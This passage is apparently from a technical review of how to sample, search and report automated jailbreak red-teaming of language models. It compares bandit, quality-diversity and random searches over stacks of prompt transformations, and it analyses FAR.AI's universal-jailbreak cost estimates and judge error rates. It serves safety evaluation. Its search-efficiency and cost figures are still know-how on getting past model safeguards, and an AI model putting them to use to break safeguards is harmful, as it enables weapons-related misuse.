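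Methods called *bandits* control this trade-off directly. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the best machine so far is *exploitation*, and trying the others to learn about their payouts is *exploration*.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* applied a bandit algorithm to combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics. At each step, a small neural network predicts how likely each of 500 random combinations is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm draws a random score for each combination from the predicted range and tests the one with the highest score. A combination with an uncertain prediction can therefore be chosen even if its predicted success rate is mediocre. The algorithm then uses the result to update the network.

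The researchers ran one version that explored widely and another that exploited early successes. The table compares both versions with random combinations in 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024.

| | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among the successes | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
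| Average similarity of the requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The exploiting version had five times as many successes as random combinations but only 22 percent more distinct requests, and those requests were more similar to each other. The exploring version had fewer successes but covered the most requests, with almost the same average similarity as the random ones. The number of distinct requests followed the same pattern on the other two target models. So a guided search can increase both yield and variety, but the highest-yield setting did not have the greatest variety.

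The exploiting version concentrated on certain requests much more than on certain tactics. Against Mistral 7B, it used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes. The paper infers that the models had safeguards against particular kinds of request rather than particular kinds of tactic. If so, much of the bandit's advantage came from choosing easier requests. That would strengthen the same concern about the evolutionary search in STELLAR.

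### Keeping the best attack of each kind

A *quality-diversity* method keeps attacks varied by dividing the possible attacks into categories and keeping the best one found in each. It compares a new attack only with others in the same category, so one very effective kind of attack can't displace the other kinds.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encoding options and six ranges of prompt length. The algorithm selects attacks from the filled cells, changes or combines them, and runs the new attacks. A new attack enters the grid if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the attack already there.

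After 30 rounds of 30 prompts, the search had filled only 36 of the 216 cells, and progress had stopped after about 20 rounds. If all cells were equally likely, 900 random prompts would leave only about three empty. Either the search stayed close to the attacks it already had, or many cells were impossible to fill, perhaps because a given strategy and encoding always produce prompts of similar length. The experiment had no random baseline, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

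The grid also keeps the best failed attempt, so a filled cell doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. The results are weak evidence about real vulnerability because Mitra used one generic placeholder request and a judge that looked for refusal phrases. Mitra estimates that this judge was wrong about 12 percent of the time.

The experiment shows how guided search can stall. Every kind of attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same intermediate score, so the algorithm could not use the scores to choose among them. The same would happen with a model that refuses everything.

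*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed budget creates tension between yield and variety. An attacker model can raise its success rate by relying on a few effective strategies and topics, but its successful prompts are then less varied. One remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the successful prompts used to train the attacker. Another is to show it an earlier successful prompt and tell it to choose a different topic.

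Hu and colleagues measure variety by counting the topics among 1,000 successful prompts, or all of them if there are fewer. Fixing the number of prompts makes the comparison fairer, because a method doesn't score higher just by finding more successes. In the STELLAR comparison, fixing the number would probably have put the evolutionary search further behind random tests on the weaker models.

### Conclusions about untested stacks

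Random sampling has a clear advantage when the tester wants to generalise beyond the sampled stacks. Based on FAR.AI's random pool, an estimated 5.0 to 8.0 percent of all stacks drawn this way would be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and 1.1 to 2.8 percent would be on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals and use FAR.AI's judge and threshold.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a result of zero in 1,000 puts the share below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. In a space of 868 million stacks, 0.3 percent is still 2.6 million stacks.

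The expert's 500 stacks don't support any such limit because they weren't drawn at random, but they were a harder test. Stacks from the same list broke Grok 4.5 in 77 percent of cases, so their complete failure against Claude Fable 5 is good evidence that its safeguards handle this style of attack better than Grok 4.5's. We can infer little from this about stacks the expert would never have chosen.

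A failure rate from an adaptive search is even harder to generalise. The 27 percent failure rate for GPT-5-Chat in STELLAR describes the prompts the algorithm selected, and would probably change with a longer search or different settings. Knowledge of which attacks tend to work can carry over to another model. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, a bandit trained to exploit weaknesses in Mistral 7B succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 9 percent for random combinations. Training directly on Llama 3 raised the rate to 45 percent.

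A covering array guarantees that certain combinations are tested, but the average failure rate over its tests may be a biased estimate of the rate over the whole space. The tester can remove this bias by randomly shuffling which of a factor's transformations each symbol in the array stands for, separately for each factor, before building the prompts. Each test is then, on its own, a uniform random draw from the space, so the average failure rate is an unbiased estimate. The tests still depend on each other, so the usual confidence interval doesn't apply, but the tester can run several separately shuffled arrays and compare their averages. Shuffling works only if the transformations can be combined freely, because otherwise it could produce forbidden combinations.

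### How many pairs the random sample covered

By the random-coverage formula, FAR.AI's 1,000 random stacks should have included about 377 (91 percent) of the 414 pairs of core strategy and re-encoding. About 89 of those pairs would have appeared in only one stack, where another transformation might have kept them from working.

The estimate depends on the re-encoding options being equally likely. If half of the stacks had no re-encoding and the rest used one of the 17 at random, coverage would fall to about 74 percent. FAR.AI could calculate the exact figure from its list of stacks.

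The expert's list could cover far fewer pairs, because the red-teamer left out blocks that seemed unpromising. For example, a list that used only six of the 18 re-encoding options could cover at most 23 × 6 = 138 pairs, or a third of the total, however many stacks it contained.

### The best case for each strategy

Covering arrays are most useful when one unusual combination reliably causes a failure and nothing else does. FAR.AI's random sample found no failures, but it can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. Each strategy-encoding pair makes up 0.24 percent of the space, so attacks using one pair could succeed every time without contradicting that result.

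If such a pair worked regardless of the other transformations in the stack, a 414-test array would certainly find it. The same number of random tests would have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and 1,000 would have a 91 percent chance. A guided search would have nothing to learn from until it happened to test the right pair. An array is also the natural choice when a developer must show that the tests included every pair on an agreed list.

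Random sampling is best for estimating how common failures are or comparing models. It doesn't assume that failures involve only a few factors, and the tester can stop at a planned number of tests or extend the sample later without redesigning it. When the factors have few levels, it also covers most low-order combinations, so a covering array's coverage guarantee adds little. STELLAR's results are consistent with this.

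Guided search is best for showing that a safeguard can fail, or for collecting many successful attacks that the developer can use to train a better safeguard. It works well if successful attacks resemble each other, because each one then helps to find more. FAR.AI's results on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show how large the advantage can be when an expert already knows what tends to work. An adaptive algorithm may have no successes to learn from if the model refuses nearly everything, but an expert can still use knowledge gained from other models.

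## What a search costs under a fixed budget

Whichever way a tester chooses the stacks, each one uses up part of the budget. For one target model, the total is roughly

cost = stacks × requests per stack × tries per request × (price of an answer + price of judging it)

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The tokens a model generates, including any hidden reasoning, cost more than those in the prompt. The last column below gives the price of one attempt, assuming 2,000 tokens of prompt and 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

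| Target model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | 5 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | 10 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | 25 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | 42 cents |

The first two rows come from the developers' price lists, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5* and a page from Google. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives Sol's price before a cut in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives Fable 5's price. At these prices, the same search costs about eight times as much on Fable 5 as on Grok 4.5. The real difference may be smaller, because a request that a filter blocks before the model starts writing uses no output tokens. Filters blocked every untransformed request that Timm and colleagues sent to Fable 5.

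Judging the answers also costs money. FAR.AI's judge makes three calls to a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, for every answer. If each call uses 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, judging an answer costs about one cent at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. That adds nearly 20 percent to the cost of an attempt on Grok 4.5 and about 2 percent on Fable 5.

Comparisons of attack methods often ignore the resources each search uses. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that two studies can use the same requests and judge while one method gets far more tries than the other, so it gives every method the same number of calls to the target. Other researchers add up the computation used by the attacker, the target and the judge.

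### Breadth against reliability

With a fixed budget, testing more stacks means making fewer attempts with each one. Suppose a tester can make 8,000 attempts in one harm domain, and that one stack in a hundred works on 80 percent of requests while the rest work on 5 percent. The tester keeps any stack that succeeds on at least half of the requests it is tested on.

| Stacks × requests | Working stacks in the sample | Working stacks kept | Other stacks kept | Chance that the sample has no working stack |
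|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 × 1 | 80 | 64 | 396 | almost none |
| 1,000 × 8 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.4 | almost none |
| 111 × 72 | 1.1 | 1.1 | almost none | 33% |

A tester who sends one request per stack ends up with 460 candidates, most of them useless. Sending 72 requests per stack gives a result the tester can trust, but leaves a one-in-three chance of never trying a stack that works.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes the same problem for an attacker who has n known jailbreaks and T requests. Trying every jailbreak on every request takes nT attempts. An attacker limited to T attempts could try each jailbreak on T/n requests and keep the best. But the researchers easily found an order of requests for which this method picked an inferior jailbreak against Llama 3.1 70B. Shuffling the requests makes this less likely, though a small sample can still be misleading.

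### Three stages of screening

A tester can get both breadth and reliability by testing every stack briefly and spending the rest of the budget on the promising ones. Timm and colleagues did this in three stages, scoring each combination of stack, model and domain separately:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | all 1,500 stacks on all four models |
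| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 | combinations that passed stage 1 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 | combinations that passed stage 2 |

Stage 1 covers five domains, so it takes 1,500 × 4 × 40 = 240,000 attempts, which would cost about $49,000 at the example prices above. Running every stack on all 360 requests would take 2.16 million attempts and cost about $444,000.

The first stage has a deliberately low pass mark of four successes in eight. With a perfect judge, a stack that works 75 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing, compared with 6 percent for a stack that works 20 percent of the time and about 1 in 2,700 for one that works 5 percent of the time. A good stack is more likely to fail the last stage by chance, because a stack with a true rate of exactly 75 percent reaches the required 54 successes in 72 only about 56 percent of the time.

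Screening saves less when most stacks work. Stage 1 took 20,000 attempts for the expert's 500 stacks on Grok 4.5. The 385 that were universal jailbreaks then needed at least 64 more requests each, or at least 24,600 in total.

### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak. Their imagined attacker draws stacks in random order, screens each on eight requests, runs a longer test on those that pass, and stops at the first stack to pass both. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost in one domain is

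cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × V/W × D

Here c is the average price of an attempt on that model, and the bracketed term is the average number of requests per stack. Every stack gets eight requests, and the share s that pass the screen get another 95. If 7 percent pass, the average is about 15.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants to distinguish a stack that works 75 percent of the time from one that works 85 percent of the time. The test should wrongly accept the weaker stack at most 5 percent of the time and correctly accept the stronger one 80 percent of the time. The required number of requests is

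[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for those two error rates. FAR.AI's own final stage had only 72 requests per domain, so nobody ran this test. It exists only in the cost model.

The pass mark in the formula doesn't match the calculation. To keep false acceptances at 5 percent, the mark would have to be about 85 successes out of 103. The formula sets it at 78, which a stack with a true success rate of exactly 75 percent reaches about half the time.

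The attacker has to try V/W stacks on average, where V is the number of stacks in the pool and W is the sum of each stack's chance of passing both tests. Before calculating a stack's chance of passing the longer test, Timm and colleagues adjust its measured success rate. Rates of 50 percent or less become zero, rates of 90 percent or more become 100, and rates in between are placed on a sliding scale from 30 to 100. A stack with a measured rate of 70 percent then adds about 0.01 to W, one at 75 percent adds 0.36 and one at 80 percent adds 0.96. If 18 of 1,000 stacks are nearly certain to pass and the rest are nearly certain to fail, the attacker tries about 56 on average.

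D raises the estimated cost when the successful stacks resemble each other. It is the raw number of successes divided by the effective number from the previous section. For n equally good stacks with an average overlap of r, D equals 1 + (n − 1)r. With ten stacks and an average overlap of 0.5, the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as it would be with no overlap.

Timm and colleagues justify D by comparing near-duplicates to a single needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than many scattered ones. But the attacker in the model draws stacks at random, so similarity among the working stacks doesn't slow the search. If 63 of 1,000 stacks work, the first success comes after about 16 draws on average, however much the 63 have in common. If all 1,000 stacks worked and overlapped by a quarter, the first draw would succeed, yet the formula would predict about 250 tries. D helps measure how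 many distinct weaknesses a model has, but it overstates how many tries it takes to break a weak model.

### Costs with and without screening

For comparison, Timm and colleagues calculated the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and runs the 103-request test on every stack:

| Model and domain | With screening | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 | $719 | 7.0 |
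| Grok 4.5, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.5, explosives | $164 | $925 | 5.6 |
| Grok 4.5, cyber | $206 | $954 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 | $3,300 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, radiological and nuclear | $393 | $2,800 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, explosives | $316 | $1,900 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | $581 | $6,200 | 10.7 |

The ratio approaches its maximum of 103/8, or about 13, when almost no stack passes the screen. If screening changes only the number of requests per stack, the ratios suggest that about 15 percent of stacks passed for Grok 4.5 in cyber, 7 percent for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, and under 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry.

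### The $58 and $278 averages

FAR.AI calculated its headline figures for the two weaker models, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by dividing the total spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, rather than by using this formula. It found 63 and 18 jailbreaks respectively, which implies total spending of about $3,650 and $5,000.

*TRACE* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, dividing the average budget per attack by the success rate. For Grok 4.5, this is $3.65 per stack divided by 6.3 percent. The number of stacks cancels out, so a larger search makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change its expected value. If spending per stack is treated as fixed, the confidence intervals for the two success rates give plausible ranges for the average cost per success of $46 to $73 for Grok 4.5 and about $180 to $450 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

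The weakest domain can differ between the two measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 on average in cyber, its cheapest domain. Under the formula, cyber is the most expensive of the model's domains with any jailbreaks. The correction for near-duplicates may explain part of this reversal, since it partly cancels the benefit of finding many successes.

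The announcement also says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain tested. That goes beyond the technical report, where a stack is universal if it reaches 75 percent in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

### How much the assumptions matter

Timm and colleagues recalculated the formula with different settings, and the size of the screen affected the results most. The figures below are medians over the five domains.

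| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| none | $925 | $3,300 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (used) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

Three requests per stack would have been cheaper than eight. Raising the share of successes required in the eight-request screen from 50 to 75 percent also lowered the median costs, to $120 and $325. At 85 percent, Gemini's median rose to $414 because the screen discarded more of the stacks that worked.

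The estimated cost also depends on the margin chosen for the longer test, and changes roughly in proportion to the number of requests. Distinguishing 75 from 80 percent takes 441 requests, while distinguishing 75 from 95 percent takes 21.

Raising the bar for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost because the test needs fewer requests. With the margin fixed at ten points, it needs 142 requests at a bar of 60 percent but only 25 at 90 percent. Better jailbreaks should still be harder to find, and an attacker who wants a 90 percent jailbreak wouldn't save money this way.

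The models ranked in the same order at every setting, with Grok 4.5 cheapest, Gemini 3.1 Pro next and the other two more expensive. This supports the ranking more than the dollar amounts. The analysis didn't vary the judge's error rates or the way the random stacks were drawn, and it applied the correction for near-duplicates throughout.

### How FAR.AI checked its judge

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. They weren't subject experts, so they assessed whether an answer was specific, usable and relevant, but not whether it was correct. Four hundred of the answers came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split about evenly between ones the judge had accepted and ones it had rejected. The other 200 were chosen at random from the answers of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of labels mostly agreed.

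At first, the judge seemed to have missed 74 of 260 real successes (28.5 percent) and wrongly accepted 10 of 340 failures. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judge on 18 of them. The final error rates were 23.6 percent for misses and 2.3 percent for false alarms. The reviewers didn't recheck answers on which the judge and the first label agreed, so the second round could not reveal new errors.

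The miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI drew the sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, people found real successes in 58 of the 206 answers that the judge had rejected, or 28 percent. If that proportion held in a sweep where the judge rejects 90 percent of answers instead of half, the judge would miss about 72 percent of real successes. The proportion may well be lower in a random sweep, where more of the rejected answers are plain refusals, but confirming this would require people to check a random sample of those rejected answers.

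The judge's miss rate for the strongest models is unknown. The first round of labels included five successes by GPT-5.5, all of which the judge missed, but the second round reclassified all five as failures. That left no confirmed success from either strong model to test the judge on.

### What judge errors do to the screening

If the judge independently misses each success with probability 0.236, a stack that works 75 percent of the time passes the first screen with probability 0.78 instead of 0.97. False alarms raise this slightly, to 0.79. The probability of passing falls much more at the final stage, because the pass mark there is close to what even a stack that always works would score on average.

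| True success rate | Average measured rate | Passes stage 1 | Passes stage 2 | Passes stage 3 | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 98% | over 99% | 67% | 65% |
| 90% | 69% | 93% | 99% | 16% | 15% |
| 75% | 58% | 79% | 84% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last column treats the stages as independent. With a perfect judge, the stack in the bottom row would pass all three stages about 54 percent of the time. FAR.AI's undercount of universal jailbreaks could therefore be large, which would make its cost estimates for the weaker models too high.

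Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since the judge may reject most answers from a stack that makes the model format them strangely. The miss rate also varies by domain, from 11 percent in cyber to 33 percent in biology. A stack that truly works 90 percent of the time would pass the final stage about 87 percent of the time in cyber but less than 1 percent in biology. Differences between domains therefore partly reflect the judge's misses. Filters probably also explain some of the biology result, because they blocked more than 80 percent of the plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 before the model could answer.

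A tester can correct for misses by lowering the pass marks. With FAR.AI's overall error rates, a true rate of 75 percent corresponds to a measured rate of 58 percent, or about 42 successes out of 72. Lowering the first screen's pass mark to three successes out of eight would keep 94 percent of stacks with that true rate, instead of 79 percent. People could then label the answers from the few stacks that reach the end.

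### When real successes are rare

False alarms become the larger problem when the model is well defended. If one answer in a hundred were a real success, a judge with FAR.AI's error rates that graded 100,000 answers would accept 764 of the 1,000 real successes and about 2,280 failures. Three-quarters of the apparent successes would then be mistakes. If one answer in a thousand were a real success, 97 percent of the apparent successes would be mistakes.

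Requiring several successes removes most of these mistakes. If the errors are independent, a stack that never works would get four false alarms in eight requests about one time in 55,000. But if the judge consistently misreads one style of answer, the same stack can pass every stage. The accepted answers are few enough to check by hand. Finding successes the judge missed takes more work, because they are scattered among tens of thousands of rejected answers.

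### What finding nothing proves

If a search tries n random stacks and finds no universal jailbreaks, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of stacks that are universal jailbreaks is about 3/n. With a share that high, a search of n stacks would find none only about 5 percent of the time. This *rule of three* gives the previous section's limit of 0.3 percent for 1,000 stacks.

More testing lowers the limit only slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a space of 100 million stacks contains no universal jailbreak, a tester would have to run 95 million different stacks, because a single working one could be anywhere in the space.

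The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every universal jailbreak in the sample. If the tester recognises only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(nd). By the table above, d is 15 percent for stacks that truly work on 90 percent of requests in a domain. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks would then limit such stacks to about 2 percent of the space instead of 0.3 percent. For stacks that work on exactly 75 percent of requests, d is so small that the result sets no useful limit. These figures assume independent errors and use a miss rate that FAR.AI could measure only on weaker models.

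### The $14,200 floor

For cells where the search found nothing, W is close to zero and the formula would give an enormous cost, so Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three and set W to 3. They report a cost of ">$14.2k" and say they are 95 percent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists.

The floor applies to average spending, so some attackers will spend less. If 0.3 percent of stacks work, an attacker needs about 334 tries on average, but roughly one in ten would succeed within the first 33, at a tenth of the average cost. The floor also rises with the size of the test. If ten thousand random stacks had been tested without a success, the floor would have been ten times as high for the same safeguards.

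The floor is the same for every empty cell, which is odd because the formula uses each model's own price. An attempt on Fable 5 can cost several times as much as one on Grok 4.5, yet both have the same floor in biology. The floor is also $14,200 with or without screening, although screening should make a fruitless search about 13 times cheaper.

Timm and colleagues don't explain this, but they most likely calculated one limit and used it everywhere. With 1,000 stacks and no correction for near-duplicates, 334 tries at 103 requests each come to about 34,400 attempts. At $14,200, that is 41 cents per attempt, close to the example price for Fable 5. If the attacker used only the eight-request screen, the same floor would work out to more than $5 per attempt, which isn't plausible at these prices. The published floor therefore seems to include the cost of the full test on nearly every stack.

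If so, it is too high for the attacker the formula describes. When no stack passes the screen, 334 tries take about 2,670 attempts, or roughly $1,100 at 41 cents each. On Grok 4.5 in biology, 334 tries would cost about $140 at the example price of 5 cents per attempt. FAR.AI reports a more than hundredfold gap between the strongest and weakest models, but on these figures the gap might be closer to tenfold. It could also be far larger, because a floor sets no upper limit on the true cost.

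Price changes affect these figures even when the safeguards stay the same. OpenAI's August cut to $4 and $20 reduced the cost of the example attempt on Sol by about a third. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, a fifth less than its predecessor. Reporting the number of attempts as well as the dollar cost helps readers avoid mistaking cheaper tokens for weaker safeguards.

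### Attackers who adapt

All these estimates are for an attacker who draws stacks at random and learns nothing from refusals. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, mainly because of their cost. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, calls the test a minimum standard in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks are especially useful against robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress.

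The omission matters most for the models on which FAR.AI found nothing. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Claude Fable 5, they developed a single-turn jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

The institute often measures effort in expert time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies describes this time increasing from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's floor. This estimate leaves out the experts' years of prior experience, and the institute's definition of a universal jailbreak may differ from FAR.AI's 75 percent rule.

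Other omissions lower the estimate. The formula assumes that the attacker gets FAR.AI's toolkit, a judge and a set of suitable test requests for free. It also leaves out the risk that a provider will notice thousands of requests about weapons and close the account. An unskilled attacker working alone might spend more than the formula predicts. A skilled attacker could still spend much less than the floor by using a different method.

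## A worked sampling plan and how to report its results

Suppose an evaluator can use 20,000 queries to test one model in one harm domain, with 12 transformations and up to three slots. Without repeats, there are 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. If each transformation had only one version, the evaluator would hardly need to sample, because running all 1,452 stacks on eight requests each would take 11,616 queries. But a persona can be worded in many ways, and a translation can use many target languages. With five versions of each transformation, there are 3,300 pairs and 165,000 triples, and the same test would take about 1.3 million queries.

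One possible split of the budget is:

| Part | Design | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and single transformations | 13 conditions × 100 requests | 1,300 |
| Pairwise array | 144 rows × 20 requests | 2,880 |
| Random stacks | 300 stacks × 8 requests | 2,400 |
| Guided search | chosen from earlier results | 8,000 |
| Confirmation | 40 candidates × 103 unseen requests | 4,120 |
| Judge audit | answers labelled by people | 1,300 |

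The plan needs 203 requests: 100 for the first four parts and 103 held back until the confirmation. The plan counts each audited answer as one query, although a human label usually costs more. The evaluator should fix the pass marks and the rule for choosing candidates before seeing any results.

### What each part can establish

The baseline part runs the same 100 requests plain and with each transformation alone, rotating through the versions. It shows whether the model refuses plain requests and which transformations work by themselves. It also supplies three of the four cells needed to measure an interaction between two transformations, although 100 requests per cell would reveal only very large interactions.

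The 144-row array includes every pair of choices for any two slots, and each row gets 20 requests. Twelve rows repeat a transformation, so an evaluator who forbids repeats can use those 240 requests to test stacks of two. A pair that succeeds 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of producing at least one success in a row's 20 requests, if the third transformation doesn't block it. Twenty requests per row are too few to rank the rows reliably, because a measured rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

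Only the random part of the sample can be used to estimate how common failures are. For each stack, the length is drawn first, with a one-third chance of two transformations and a two-thirds chance of three. The transformations and their versions are then drawn at random. Without the separate draw for length, 98 percent of the stacks would have three transformations. Each stack is tested on eight requests drawn at random from the 100. If the average success rate is 10 percent and the stacks' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 2.4 points. Treating the 2,400 answers as independent would wrongly halve it, because answers from the same stack tend to agree. If no stack in the random sample is a universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the share of such draws that would be, assuming that the evaluator would have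 recognised one.

In the guided part, the evaluator looks for the most effective stacks. The evaluator might try 500 new stacks, some of them variations on earlier successes and some from an expert, on eight requests each, and then retest the best 160 from all parts on 25 other requests. The 40 best go on to the confirmation. The success rates from this part mostly reflect the evaluator's choices.

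Confirming the candidates on new requests removes the luck that helped them get selected. With the pass mark at 85 of the 103 new requests, about two of the 40 candidates would pass by chance if every candidate's true success rate were exactly 75 percent. Raising the mark to 91 would make even one such pass unlikely, but it would also reduce the chance that a stack with a true success rate of 85 percent passes, from 80 percent to about 21 percent.

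### Using the judge audit

If the judge misses as many successes as FAR.AI's, even a stack that always works would usually fail the confirmation, so the evaluator can have people label all 515 answers from five candidates named before the confirmation run. Another 600 labels go to randomly chosen answers from the random part, and the last 185 go to answers from the array and the guided search.

For the other results, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

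true rate ≈ (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

For FAR.AI's judge, a measured rate of 60 percent becomes about 78 percent after correcting for the judge's errors. The judge overstates true rates below about 9 percent and understates higher ones.

The corrected rate is less certain than the measured one because the evaluator has only estimated the judge's error rates. If the true rate in the random part is 10 percent, 600 labels would include about 60 real successes. The corrected rate's margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a perfect judge.

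Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labels to make the margin as small as possible. For this judge, about three-quarters of the labelled answers should be failures if the true rate is 10 percent, but only about 8 percent if it is 80 percent. Their correction stays valid even if successes are more common in the audit than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The evaluator should therefore check those rates separately for different kinds of stack.

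### Why the parts don't add up to one rate

Suppose the success rate is 4 percent in the baseline part, 8 percent in the array, 10 percent in the random part, 40 percent in the guided search and 65 percent in the confirmation. Pooling all 18,700 queries gives a rate of 34 percent. If the evaluator had moved 4,000 queries from the guided search to the random part, the pooled rate would have been 28 percent for the same model. The pooled rate depends on how the evaluator divided the budget, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate for any population of stacks.

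### Changing the split

Other goals call for different splits of the same 20,000 queries:

| Part | Release decision | Comparison of two models | Explanation of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and single transformations | 1,300 | 2,600 | 5,500 |
| Pairwise array | 2,880 | 0 | 0 |
| Random stacks | 1,200 | 14,400 | 0 |
| Guided search | 10,230 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 3,090 | 0 | 0 |
| All ordered pairs of four transformations | 0 | 0 | 13,200 |
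| Judge audit | 1,300 | 3,000 | 1,300 |

For a release decision, the developer mainly needs to know whether a capable attacker could find a universal jailbreak, so guided search gets the largest share. The plan keeps the array in case the developer has to document pairwise coverage. The random sample shrinks to 150 stacks. If none of them is a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks among random draws is still about 2 percent.

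A comparison of two models should test both on the same 900 random stacks and requests. A guided search would adapt to each model and so give them different tests. If the stacks' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points on each model and a correlation of 0.7 between models, the estimated difference between the models has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. With separate samples of the same size, the margin would be 2 points.

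Each model also needs its own judge audit. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate, 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other.

The comparison should also include the success rates for plain prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three of eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to transformed prompts than to plain ones. They may have been robust, failed to understand the prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testing a harmless question with the same stack of transformations would help to tell these explanations apart.

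Explaining causes requires many more requests per condition, so the evaluator has to study fewer transformations. Four transformations give 17 conditions: the plain request, the four single transformations and the 12 ordered pairs. With 1,100 queries per condition, the evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of about 7 percentage points, assuming independent requests and the success rates from the earlier two-by-two example. If the evaluator reuses requests, a generalised linear mixed model can help separate the difficulty of the requests from the effects of the transformations. NIST used such models to estimate the difficulty of benchmark questions from the results of 22 language models.

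The split should also change if the model is very robust. If the first three parts produce no successes, an adaptive search has little to guide it, and there may be no candidates to confirm. The evaluator could move the 12,120 queries for search and confirmation to random stacks and use three requests per stack instead of eight. Including the original 2,400 queries, that would test 4,840 stacks. Three requests would still catch nearly every universal jailbreak, so finding none would limit their share to about 0.06 percent of draws. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent would flag about 330 of the 14,520 answers even if none were harmful, and people would have to check them. For a release decision, it may be better to give some of these queries to an expert with attacks that worked on other models.

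For a very weak model, the baseline part may be all the evaluator needs. If plain requests already succeed half the time, the safeguards are failing without any transformation, which leaves little room to measure synergy. If one transformation is a universal jailbreak by itself, the evaluator can confirm it on the 103 reserved requests, then use the rest of the budget to test stacks without that transformation and find out whether the model has other weaknesses.

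### Reporting the whole distribution

An attack's best success rate says little about how its other versions perform. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers list every setting they tested and its success rate, and add two summary measures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) shows how far the best setting is above the average:

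VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only a few of many settings work. *Union Coverage* (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. If two settings each succeed on half of the requests, UC is 50 percent when they succeed on the same half and 100 percent when they succeed on opposite halves.

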